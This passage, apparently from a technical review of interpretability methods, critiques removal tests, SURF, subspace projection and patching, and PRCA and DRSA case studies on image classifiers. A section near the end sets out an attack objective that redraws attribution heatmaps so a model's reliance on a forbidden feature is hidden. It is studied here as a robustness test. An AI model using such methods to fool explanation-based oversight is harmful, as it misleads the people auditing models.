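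The opposite problem is that damage can lower the score without removing evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution methods with random pixel masking. Some methods removed isolated pixels, as random masking does, while others removed connected areas. Both the lost information and the unnatural pattern of isolated pixels lowered the score, so a method could do well partly by scattering the damage.

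Removing large patches and repairing the holes should reduce the effect of scattered damage. In the earlier comparison of attribution rules, LRP did much better than random removal on VGG16-TV, so scattered damage alone can't explain its good score. Such damage could matter more with four subspaces, because heatmaps that highlight different regions spread the holes over more of the image.

Several studies have tested how much the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked attribution methods under twelve versions of the test, which differed in how they filled the missing pixels, whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first, and whether they retrained the network on the altered images. The rankings were more consistent across versions with a noisy linear fill than with a fixed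 value. Filling the pixels with a generative network produced visible artefacts when 90% of them were missing.

*MambaLIFT* (2026), which tests attribution on a different kind of image classifier, fixed the average colour in advance as its main replacement for removed pixels, then repeated the evaluation with a blurred image. It also compared removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first. Chormai and colleagues used one replacement and one order. They tested all their methods under the same conditions, so the larger gaps between methods probably don't come from the choice of replacement, but a second replacement would be a worthwhile check on the smaller gaps.

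### A benchmark without removal

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that a network can behave unpredictably on the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. Their objection covers deletion inside the network as well as from the image, and it still applies when the holes are filled in.

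An alternative called SURF measures whether the explanation reproduces the model's output. The analysis covers only the last linear layer. An explanation supplies a set of concept directions for each class and a weight for each direction. For every class, not just the predicted one, SURF multiplies each concept's strength by its weight, adds up the results and compares this estimate with the model's score. One of its two error measures is the average absolute difference between the scores. The other is half the summed absolute difference between the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

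Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF on explanations whose quality they already knew. When the explanation was the model's own weights, the probability error was 0. It rose to 0.862 when they randomised the weights of the concepts and to 0.883 when they randomised the concepts too. Two earlier measures failed the same check. One ignores the weights, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. The other trains a small network to predict the output from the concepts. One version matched the model's top class 9% of the time with perfect concepts and 98% of the time with random ones.

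They then tested seven methods that find concepts without human labels. The main test used a ResNet-50 classifier with 101 object classes and five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | directions shared by all classes, five active at a time | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | MCD applied to image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
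| MCD | clusters of activations, each with a subspace | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | the same, applied recursively | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | directions chosen to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same probability error as random concepts. In the table, ICE almost always picks the model's top class but gets the probabilities badly wrong, so agreement on the top class is a weak test. They also found large errors for every method on two other networks, though the sparse autoencoder's were the smallest.

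The evaluation is somewhat harsh on methods that explain one class at a time. MCD finds its concepts for "zebra" in images of zebras, but SURF also requires them to reproduce the zebra score on images of other classes. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one reason for the large errors. They also set MCD's orthogonal complement to zero because a user can't interpret it, but MCD needs that part for its relevances to add up to the class score.

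PRCA and DRSA were not among the seven methods. SURF also doesn't apply to the middle layers where Chormai and colleagues did most of their work, because the network after those layers is not linear. At a last linear layer, DRSA's subspaces together cover the whole space, so their relevances would add up to the class score apart from the constant term, and SURF would measure no error. The same would be true of a random division into orthogonal subspaces, so SURF could not show whether DRSA had found meaningful concepts.

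PRCA would do worse, since SURF penalises a direction whose relevance exceeds the output. In the earlier example with shifted activations, the average absolute error is 1.42 for PRCA's direction and 0.50 for uncentred PCA's. Patch-flipping doesn't detect this kind of error, because doubling every value in a heatmap doesn't change the order of the patches.

Kumar and Ahuja base their case against removal tests on earlier findings about attribution methods. They did not apply their own check, which uses random explanations, to any removal test. Chormai and colleagues' random baselines come close to such a check, and patch-flipping mostly passes it. Random directions scored worst in five of the six PRCA columns, and PCA's negative relevance explains the exception.

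One result directly suggests that the two kinds of test can disagree. The HU-MCD paper reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD in a removal test. Under SURF, this held only when both methods used few concepts, and MCD was more faithful when they used more.

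## Tests that alter the activations themselves

Patch-flipping changes the image, so it tests a subspace only through its heatmap. A more direct test alters the activation vector at the chosen layer and has the later layers compute the output from the altered vector. If removing part of the vector hardly changes the output, the network didn't need that part.

### Keeping a subspace and deleting it

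Keeping only the part of $a$ inside a subspace tests whether the subspace is sufficient for the output. Deleting that part tests whether it is necessary:

$$a_{\text{keep}} = UU^\top a, \qquad a_{\text{delete}} = a - UU^\top a.$$

The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, both at 1. If the later layers compute $\max(a_1, a_2)$, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 whether we keep only the first neuron or delete it. The first neuron is then sufficient but not necessary, because the second alone also gives 1. If the later layers compute $\min(a_1, a_2)$, the output falls to 0 in both cases, so the first neuron is necessary but not sufficient.

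Projecting activations onto a subspace deletes everything outside it. If the output then collapses, the subspace isn't sufficient, and the directions outside it are necessary as a group. This result doesn't show whether the subspace itself is necessary.

In practice, a small part of a network is rarely both necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers think produce a behaviour, typically explain 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. One reason is that networks often have redundant pathways, as in the example with the maximum.

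### Projecting GPT-2 onto its principal components

PCA minimizes the error in the reconstructed activations, but this doesn't guarantee a small error in the output. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components preserve a model's predictions best if the later layers leave distances between activation vectors unchanged and the model is correct on every example. Real networks rarely meet either condition.

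Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a preprint from the company fraQtl AI Research, measured how badly this can fail in the language model GPT-2. The model has 124 million parameters and represents each token (a word or word fragment) by 768 numbers, which it updates in 12 successive blocks. After block 3, two directions hold 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top principal components and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens, so lower is better.

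| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping 256 directions removes only 0.1% of the variance, but it reduces the correct token's probability to about a third of its original value. Keeping 8 reduces it to about 1/73. The low-variance directions are clearly necessary as a group.

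The experiment doesn't support Salfati's further conclusion that the high-variance directions are not the important ones. Testing that would require deleting the top 8 directions and keeping the other 760. GPT-2 may well depend on both groups, as in the example with the minimum. The experiment also doesn't compare the top 8 directions with 8 random ones or with 8 chosen for their effect on the prediction. Keeping any 8 of the 768 directions might work badly, in which case the result would be evidence against small subspaces in general, including PRCA's.

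Some of the damage may come simply from disturbing the activations. The projections seem to apply to six consecutive blocks, so later blocks receive activations unlike those in training. Salfati saw errors build up this way in another experiment, which replaced whole blocks with linear approximations. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five consecutive blocks raised it by 151.

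The result also depends on what replaces the deleted part. The formulas above use zero, while other experimenters use the average activation or activations from a different input. The average can disrupt the model more than zero does. Skipping the feed-forward part of Mistral's last block raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the average raised it by 4.51.

The evaluation used only 16 text samples, although Salfati recommends at least 1,000 when measuring perplexity for deployment. The rise from 47 to 3,441 is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact numbers are probably not very reliable.

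It is also odd that two directions hold so much of the variance. Massive activations could be the cause. These are a few entries in a language model's activation vectors that are far larger than the rest, often at the first token. Suppose one entry equals 1,000 at the first of 256 tokens and 0 at the others, while each of the remaining 767 entries has a variance of 1. That one entry then accounts for about 84% of the total variance, although it indicates only whether a token comes first. Projecting onto the top components would preserve this signal and lose most of the information about the text. The entry could still be necessary if later layers rely on it. Salfati didn't look into this, but rerunning PCA without the first token of each sample would be a simple check.

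### Predictive directions in Mistral 7B

Salfati also compared high-variance directions in Mistral 7B with the directions that best predict later activations. Salfati found the predictive directions with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which identifies the directions in two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. The two sets were the outputs of block 15 and block 31, the last block. The top 128 directions by variance and the top 128 by CCA overlapped by only 4%.

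Salfati doesn't define overlap. A common measure is the share of the squared length of one subspace's directions that lies inside the other subspace, averaged over the directions. By that measure, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space overlap by about 3% (128/4,096). An overlap of 4% would then mean that variance barely helps in guessing which directions CCA picks, not that high-variance directions are especially bad predictors.

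CCA also makes a low overlap likely. It rescales the activations so that, apart from the effect of a small penalty term, every direction has the same variance. This removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to choose directions. CCA rescales the last block's output too, so it gives full weight to directions that may have no effect on the predicted token. If Salfati used the usual calibration set of 8,192 tokens, the number of tokens was only about equal to the combined dimensions of the two sets of activations. With so few tokens, CCA without the penalty term could find near-perfect correlations in pure noise.

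The practical difference between the two sets of directions was moderate. Salfati reports that CCA's directions, which were chosen for prediction, achieved a 23% higher $R^2$ (the share of variance predicted) than PCA's at every number of directions tried. If the difference is relative, PCA's directions predicted about four fifths as much variance as CCA's.

In a further test on GPT-2, Salfati added small amounts of noise along each of the 768 principal directions and recorded the change in the log-probability of the next token. The average effect was about the same in every direction. Salfati combines this with the formula

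$$\text{importance} = \text{variance} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

and concludes that importance is spread over many directions. But if sensitivity is the same everywhere, importance is proportional to variance, and two directions would hold 90% of it. The projection test contradicts that. Either the formula is wrong or small amounts of noise don't reveal how the model responds to removing a whole direction.

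Salfati measured sensitivity only along the principal directions, so finding it uniform there doesn't rule out the uneven sensitivity that relevance-weighted methods need. Suppose that a model's output were the sum of the strengths along all 768 principal directions. The model would be equally sensitive to each, yet its output would depend only on the activation's component along a single direction, the one that weights all 768 equally. In terms of the earlier three-matrix comparison, equal entries on the diagonal of the response matrix don't imply equal eigenvalues.

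Averaging over tokens can also hide the fact that each prediction depends on only a few directions, if those directions differ from token to token. PRCA searches for the evidence for one class at a time, so it could succeed in such a model even if no single small subspace served all predictions.

### Networks trained to compute several features

The results are easier to interpret when researchers know beforehand what the network has to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several unrelated features of the same input, each through a separate output. In the simplest case, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, so the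 two features were equally necessary for the task.

In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, which corresponded exactly to the two values of the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

Projection confirmed that this affects the output. With only two principal components, the network was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one, which improved only with four or more components. Lampinen and colleagues also ran the deletion test that is missing for GPT-2. When they removed the top components instead, the network retained the hard feature better than the easy one. So the high-variance directions were important for only one of this network's two tasks.

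To test each feature's direction separately, they computed the difference between the typical activations with the feature and without it. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference changed the network's answer for that feature on every test input. It left the answer for the other feature unchanged, except when they made an extremely large change to the hard feature. A smaller change was enough to reverse the hard feature's answers. Unlike in Salfati's test, sensitivity was clearly higher along the direction with less variance.

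The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap also arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", which have different intermediate steps. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, 2025) explains that these alternatives spread the variance over more dimensions. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted the variance due to every possible pattern of the hard feature's four digits.

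The amount of variance a feature took up also depended on details unrelated to its role. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model had to output earlier in its answer generally took up more variance than later ones.

The bias doesn't always favour simple features. In one set of image experiments, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Some networks trained with dropout slightly favoured the hard feature. High variance can therefore go with easy or hard features, depending on the architecture and training, so the bias is difficult to correct for.

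These experiments show that PCA can miss a direction the network needs. PCA didn't make the opposite error of selecting a direction the network doesn't use, because the network also used the easy feature. With relevance, the features don't compete, because one can compute it separately for each output.

### Principal components against neurons and other methods

Still, deleting high-variance directions lowered accuracy more than deleting neurons in most layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) deleted principal components from each layer in order of variance and measured how much accuracy fell, then did the same with neurons.

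These deletions are direct evidence that high-variance directions can be necessary. But deleting equal numbers of principal components and neurons isn't an equal comparison, because a top principal component holds much more of the activation than a single neuron does. In one layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while the same share required 2,782 neurons. Testing whether variance is a good way to choose directions would also require deleting directions that hold the same variance but were chosen in some other way.

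Dey and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare two rows of pictures, one showing a steady change along a component or neuron and the other showing the same pictures in random order. In every layer, participants on average identified the ordered row more reliably for principal components than for neurons. The first version of the work, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), reported more mixed results for PCA, although it didn't compare PCA with neurons. On artificial filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase, PCA failed to identify angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require orthogonal directions, identified all three.

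PCA has done less well against newer methods. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 benchmark, PCA did worse than most alternatives at steering a model's answers and detecting concepts. The alternatives included sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In another 2025 benchmark, PCA beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of where a model stores the information it uses, but it generally did worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

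Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, like PCA, learn by minimizing the squared reconstruction error, so they too favour features with high variance. PCA's worse results therefore don't show that favouring variance was the problem. Sparse autoencoders also differ from PCA in other ways, such as having more directions than dimensions and not requiring the directions to be orthogonal. PRCA and DRSA keep PCA's restrictions on both the number of directions and their orthogonality.

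### Effects that pass through rectifiers

A method that accounts for the output can still fail if it leaves out some of the routes by which activations affect the output. In *Compressing probabilistic almost-linear recurrent networks without refitting*, Fan and Obst (2026) studied networks that read their input step by step and keep their memory in a state of 64 numbers. Each update to the state is mostly linear, but 16 rectifiers (ReLUs with noisy inputs) make part of it nonlinear. The networks had to remember a number for 12 to 28 steps and then, after a cue, report either the number or its negative over four steps.

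Fan and Obst wanted to halve the state to 32 numbers without retraining. They used balanced truncation, a method from control engineering that keeps the directions that respond strongly to the inputs and strongly affect chosen measurements. Like PRCA, it combines activity and effect. They compared different choices of measurements on ten networks. To pass, a network had to stay within four preset limits on its forecast errors and stated uncertainty.

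| Measurements used to choose the 32 directions | Average forecast error | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 64 states kept) | 0.175 | 9 of 10 |
| Output | 0.258 | 1 of 10 |
| Output and 16 random directions | 0.222 | 0 of 30 |
| Output and the 16 rectifier inputs | 0.183 | 7 of 10 |

(Fan and Obst tried three random sets per network, hence the 30.)

Considering only the output was not enough. Balanced truncation counted effects on the output over all 41 steps of the task, but only those that travelled through the linear part of the network. When choosing directions, it treated the rectifiers' outputs as external inputs, so a direction that affected the output mainly by opening or closing a rectifier looked unimportant.

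The results with random directions show that some of the improvement comes from measuring more of the state, whatever the measurements are. The average forecast error was lower with the rectifier inputs than with random directions on all ten networks, but for the spread of the forecasts around their mean, the rectifier inputs did better on only six. The networks are also small and the task is artificial, so the exact numbers are unlikely to hold for image classifiers.

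This limitation applies only partly to PRCA. The gradient of a class score passes through every later ReLU that is active on the given input, so PRCA counts those routes. But the gradient is zero through a ReLU that is off, even if a larger change in the activations would turn it on. For example, if the output is $\max(0, a_1 - 2)$ and $a_1 = 1$, the slope is zero, although raising $a_1$ above 2 would change the output. In a language model, the activations at one token also affect predictions at later tokens, so relevance computed for the next token alone would miss directions that matter only for later predictions.

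### Removing connections between features

The Local Interaction Basis chooses directions in each layer by their effect on the next layer, so it covers more routes of influence than a single output score does. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it by intervening on connections instead of whole directions. To cut the connection between two features in adjacent layers, they set the first feature to zero when computing the second, but kept its actual value when computing everything else. They estimated each connection's strength with integrated gradients, then cut as many connections as possible, starting with the weakest, while keeping the network's accuracy at or above a chosen level.

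If a basis separates the computation well, one should be able to cut most connections. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, the Local Interaction Basis needed fewer connections than PCA. On two language models, GPT-2 and the much smaller Tinystories-1M, its connections were sparser than PCA's in some cases but still fairly dense.

Bushnaq and colleagues mention two weaknesses of the test. If the connection strengths are poorly estimated, it may cut an important connection early and make the basis look worse than it is. Cutting connections can also produce activations that the network never normally has. Still, the method's advantage over PCA largely disappeared in language models even though it takes account of the network's response, so the problems there can't all come from choosing directions by variance.

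### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified a problem with interventions on subspaces in general. They studied activation patching, which replaces the part of an activation vector inside a subspace with the corresponding part from another input. Even if the output changes as it would if some feature had changed, this does not establish that the subspace represents the feature and that the model uses it, because the intervention may have activated a pathway that is normally dormant.

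A small example, not from their paper, shows how this can happen. Let a feature $x$ be either 1 or −1. A layer of three neurons produces $(x, 0, x)$, and the later layers compute $y = 2a_2 + a_3$. The first neuron equals the feature but has no effect on the output. Changing the second would affect the output strongly, but it is always 0. Only the third neuron passes the feature on, so the output is $x$.

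Now suppose we use the direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third neuron. For an input with $x = 1$, we replace the component along $u$ with that of an input with $x = -1$. The activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to −1, exactly as if the feature had changed, although the third neuron keeps its original value. This happens because the replacement uses the difference in the first neuron to change the second, whose effect on the output then outweighs the third's.

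Projection and deletion don't reveal the problem either. For $x = 1$, the outputs are:

| Subspace | Output if kept | Output if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed direction $u$ | 1 | 0 |
| First neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 1 |
| First and second neurons together | 0 | 1 |

The direction $u$ appears both sufficient and necessary, just like the third neuron. But $u$ lies in the plane spanned by the first two neurons, and deleting both of them together has no effect. Deleting only $u$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, so the deletion itself turns on the second neuron and causes the damage.

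This suggests two checks. One is to delete a larger subspace that contains the candidate and see whether the damage disappears. The other is to compare the altered activations with those that real inputs produce. Here, any value other than 0 in the second neuron would be a warning.

Because the later layers in this example are linear, the relevance of a subspace equals the output when we keep only that subspace, so relevance can't distinguish $u$ from the third neuron. If $x$ is 1 on every image of a class, PRCA's top direction is about $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$, with a relevance of 2.08. This direction mixes the real pathway with the ignored neuron and the dormant one. PRCA was already shown to go wrong with both kinds of neuron, and here an intervention would seem to confirm its choice.

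Makelov and colleagues distinguish controlling a model's output from explaining how the model normally produces it, two aims that people often combine. The direction $u$ works well for control, so they don't conclude that subspace interventions are useless. But $u$ is wrong as an explanation, because the model never uses that route on normal inputs.

### Testing PRCA's subspaces

None of these experiments used PRCA or DRSA, and the benchmarks by Chormai and colleagues altered only the images. Projection and deletion tests in the middle layers would strengthen the case that PRCA describes what a network uses, because the part of the network that follows is nonlinear and the results wouldn't simply reproduce the relevance scores.

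In the published results for VGG16-TV with LRP, PRCA's single direction had more relevance than the whole layer. If relevance predicts the effect of a projection, keeping only this direction out of 512 should leave the class score intact or even raise it. It could also raise the scores of other classes, so the test should record whether the network still classifies the image correctly. PRCA's direction would have to outperform random directions and those from PCA and the response matrix $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$ to show that relevance is a better criterion than variance.

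## Case studies on image classifiers

Chormai and colleagues tried their methods on three practical problems: a class that VGG16 partly recognises by a watermark, the visual differences between butterfly species, and images altered to produce misleading heatmaps. Two later papers used DRSA or PRCA to help make networks smaller.

### The watermark on cartons

Many carton photographs in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually in the middle of the picture. VGG16-TV learned to treat these characters as evidence for "carton". Researchers call such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Measuring accuracy on new images doesn't reveal the problem if those images have the same watermarks.

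Chormai and colleagues used DRSA to divide a middle layer of the network into four subspaces and looked at each subspace's heatmaps for a few training images. Only the fourth subspace's heatmaps highlighted the watermark clearly. They then labelled 100 other carton images by hand and found the watermark on 42. Scoring each image by the relevance of the fourth subspace separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.909. The AUROC is the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

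They compared this with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which earlier researchers had used to find the flaw. SpRAy clusters ordinary heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few typical images from each cluster. For this comparison, they used four clusters and scored each image by its distance from a cluster's centre. The best cluster reached an AUROC of 0.842.

With so few images, a standard formula gives standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04 for the two values, so the difference of 0.067 could partly be due to chance. The comparison also favoured SpRAy, because Chormai and colleagues used the SpRAy cluster that did best on the labelled images, whereas they had picked the DRSA subspace by eye. The watermark's position probably helped SpRAy too, since whole heatmaps are easier to cluster when the artefact is always in the same place. They expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when the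 position varies, but they didn't test this.

### Subtracting the watermark's relevance

Once they had identified the subspace, they used it to correct the carton score:

$$f^{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\; R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\big).$$

Here $R_4(x)$ is the relevance of the fourth subspace for image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[R_4]$ is its average over carton training images. The formula subtracts only the excess over this average.

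The correction subtracts only the excess of $R_4$ over its average, because the subspace also contains contributions unrelated to the watermark, many of them negative. Subtracting a negative number raises the carton score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average relevance is 2. A watermarked image with a carton score of 12 and a relevance of 5 has an excess of 3, so its score falls to 9. An unmarked picture of a crate with a carton score of 6 and a relevance of −3 has no excess, so its score stays at 6, whereas subtracting all of $R_4$ would raise it to 9.

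The correction does not remove all of the watermark's relevance. Many of the carton images used to compute the average have watermarks, so the average already includes some of that relevance.

To test the correction, Chormai and colleagues used images of cartons and of four classes that VGG16-TV often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. They put semi-transparent watermarks on 25% of the non-carton images, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction regained 3.6 percentage points. It did not lower accuracy on images without added watermarks, and it helped more when they watermarked 50% of the non-carton images.

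Subtracting the fourth subspace helped more than subtracting any of the other three in the same way, which suggests that the fourth contains the watermark. The gain alone doesn't prove this, because anything that lowers the carton score will turn some false "carton" answers into correct ones.

Retraining the network's last layer on artificially watermarked images regained 4.8 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the test had 250 images, and the gap between the two methods is only three images. The practical differences matter more. Retraining requires someone to produce watermarked images and decide how many to use, while the correction requires neither but has to compute the subspace's relevance for every new prediction.

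DRSA finds the subspaces without labels for the watermark, and Chormai and colleagues call their approach purely unsupervised, but a person still had to look at the heatmaps and recognise the fourth subspace as spurious. This is easy when the heatmap highlights characters stamped across a photograph, but it would be harder if the shortcut looked like a reasonable feature, such as the shelves behind the cartons.

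### Deleting a subspace before pruning

Danek and Ramaswamy, in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, deleted the watermark subspace inside the network instead of correcting the final score. They combined this with pruning, which shrinks a network by removing filters (neurons repeated across the image) that contribute little. They were concerned that ordinary pruning may discard a complicated but valid way of recognising a class and keep an easy shortcut.

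VGG16 was trained to distinguish two classes at a time, and DRSA was used to find four subspaces for one of the two classes. A person then looked at the heatmaps and chose the subspace that captured the spurious feature, a watermark. Images labeled for the watermark can also be used to identify this subspace. After the subspace's part of the activations was set to zero, the relevance of every filter was computed with LRP. Filters that mainly served the deleted subspace should have low relevance, so pruning should remove them early. Each round of pruning removed 5% of the filters and was followed by a short period of further training, until 80% were gone.

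The first test was to distinguish cartons from dugongs, which are marine mammals. Half the test images in each class had watermarks. Over five runs, the method was more accurate than ordinary LRP pruning throughout the process. It also did better on watermarked dugongs, which a network that relies on the watermark would mistake for cartons.

The second test, distinguishing crates from packets, was harder because the two classes look alike. Even before pruning, the network classified only about 60% of the watermarked packets correctly, and deleting the watermark subspace did not significantly improve its performance on these images. Danek and Ramaswamy suspect that the network learned to use the watermark again through other subspaces. This could have happened because they switched the deletion off during each period of further training and removed it entirely at the end. Running DRSA again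 after each round would help prevent this, but they found it too computationally demanding.

The method worked when the network had plenty of other evidence to use, but failed when the network depended heavily on the shortcut. The carton experiment also lacks two controls: deleting a different subspace before pruning, and deleting the watermark subspace without pruning. Without these, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right subspace.

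Their choice of LRP rule is another weakness. The rule ignores negative contributions, which Sixt and colleagues criticised, so the filter ranking may depend less on the class than it should. Danek and Ramaswamy also point out that DRSA has trouble separating features that occur in the same place, such as blond hair and light skin. This could be a serious problem for anyone who wants to delete one such feature and keep the other.

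### Patterns on butterfly wings

In the second case, Chormai and colleagues used DRSA to learn about the data rather than to correct a model. They wanted to know which visual patterns distinguish six ImageNet butterfly classes and which patterns several of the classes share. They chose NFNet-F0 because it was the most accurate of their ImageNet networks, and extracted eight subspaces from an early layer using 125 training images per class.

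To match subspaces to classes, they compared quantiles of relevance on the validation images. Subspace $k$ matches a class if

$$Q_{0.75}[R_k \mid \text{class}] > Q_{0.85}[R_k].$$

The left side is the relevance that the top quarter of the class's images exceed. The right side is the relevance that the top 15% of all butterfly images exceed. The rule uses the top quarter because a pattern may be visible in only some of a class's images, for example when the butterfly has its wings closed.

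A match means that about 13 of the class's 50 images are among the 45 highest of all 300. If relevance had nothing to do with class, about one of the 48 possible pairs would pass by chance. Ten passed:

| Subspace | Matching classes | Pattern in the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | ringlet, sulphur | yellow surfaces |
| S2, S3, S6 | cabbage | – |
| S4 | monarch, admiral | white dots |
| S5 | monarch | orange and black wing texture |
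| S7 | admiral | prominent orange pattern |
| S8 | ringlet | dotted pattern on the wings |

An ordinary heatmap of a monarch wouldn't show that part of the evidence is a white-dot pattern that also counts towards "admiral". The two classes differ in their second subspace, which is S5 for the monarch and S7 for the admiral. The sixth class, the lycaenid butterfly, has no match, so the analysis doesn't identify any pattern specific to it.

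The matches are probably not due to chance, but the descriptions are less certain because they come from the researchers' own reading of the heatmaps. No butterfly expert checked them, and no user study tested whether other people would describe the subspaces the same way. A typical image may also show the patterns less clearly than the examples do, because for each class Chormai and colleagues selected the image on which the weakest of the class's matching subspaces had the highest relevance. One could test the white-dot interpretation directly by painting over the dots in some monarch images and checking whether the relevance of S4 falls.

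The rule also compares relevances that explain different outputs, such as the monarch score for a monarch image and the ringlet score for a ringlet image. A class with generally higher scores could therefore pass more easily, even if its images don't show the pattern more often. Dividing each image's relevances by their total would be a simple way to check this.

### Heatmaps redrawn by an attacker

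Someone can alter an image so slightly that it looks the same to a person and the network's output hardly changes, but the heatmap becomes completely different. For example, an attacker could use this to hide the fact that a model relies on a forbidden feature. An existing attack finds the altered image $x'$ by minimising

$$\|E(x') - E_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the heatmap, $E_{\text{target}}$ is the heatmap the attacker wants and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The first term changes the heatmap, and the second keeps the prediction where it was.

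Chormai and colleagues applied this attack to VGG16-TV's heatmaps for 50 validation images of Tibetan terriers. The targets were heatmaps of random images from other classes, rescaled to keep the total relevance about the same. The researchers had already run PRCA on 500 normal training images of the breed, and they used its first component to split each manipulated heatmap into the relevance that passes through this component and the remainder.

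The attack succeeded in making the full heatmaps closer to the targets than to the originals. But the part from the first PRCA component was still closer to the original heatmap. In the remainder, the positive relevance resembled the target, while the negative relevance resembled part of the original heatmap with the sign reversed.

This suggests that the attack leaves evidence for the dog in the first component but makes the remainder cancel most of it. The two parts add up to the full heatmap at every pixel. Suppose the first component still assigns a relevance of 5 to the dog's head and 0 to a patch of background. If the remainder assigns −4 to the head and +4 to the background, the full heatmap shows 1 on the head and 4 on the background.

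Using the first component as a defence would be premature. Adding more PRCA components made the heatmap resemble the target again, so the user would have to know how many to include. The attacker was also trying to change only the full heatmap. An attacker who knew about PRCA could try to change the first component's heatmap instead, and Chormai and colleagues didn't test whether that would work.

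They present the case as a proof of concept, and it covers one class, one network and one layer. They didn't compare the first component with other fixed directions, such as the top PCA direction. Any direction computed beforehand from normal images might resist the attack to some degree, so the result may have little to do with relevance.

### Training a smaller network

*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi et al., 2026) adapts PRCA to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". In this paper, the student needs only a few of the teacher's classes, such as types of truck. The method, SubDistill, trains the student to match the teacher's output and, at several layers, the part of the teacher's activations inside a chosen subspace.

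The first attempt to choose the subspace used the original PRCA objective and gave poor results. When the activations of a ResNet18 layer were projected onto PRCA subspaces of increasing size, accuracy on ImageNet's domestic cats rose, levelled off and returned to its original value only after directions with negative eigenvalues were included. With the leading directions alone, the network did reasonably well on two of the classes and misclassified almost all images from the others.

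The earlier benchmarks lacked this kind of projection test, and PRCA did badly on it, even though the directions it ranked last mattered for accuracy. However, the test pooled several classes, and the leading directions favoured the classes that the network predicts with the widest margin, so it is weaker evidence about PRCA's original use on a single class.

Their solution was to add the other two matrices from the earlier comparison. The directions are now the top eigenvectors of

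$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde a c^\top + c\tilde a^\top] + \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde a\tilde a^\top] + 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[cc^\top],$$

where $\tilde a$ is the activation vector minus its average and $c$ is the gradient of the log-ratio between the probabilities of the top two classes. They set $\beta$ so that activations and responses have equal weight overall. With the added terms, no direction can have a negative eigenvalue. In the cat experiment, the new subspace restored the original accuracy with about 100 dimensions.

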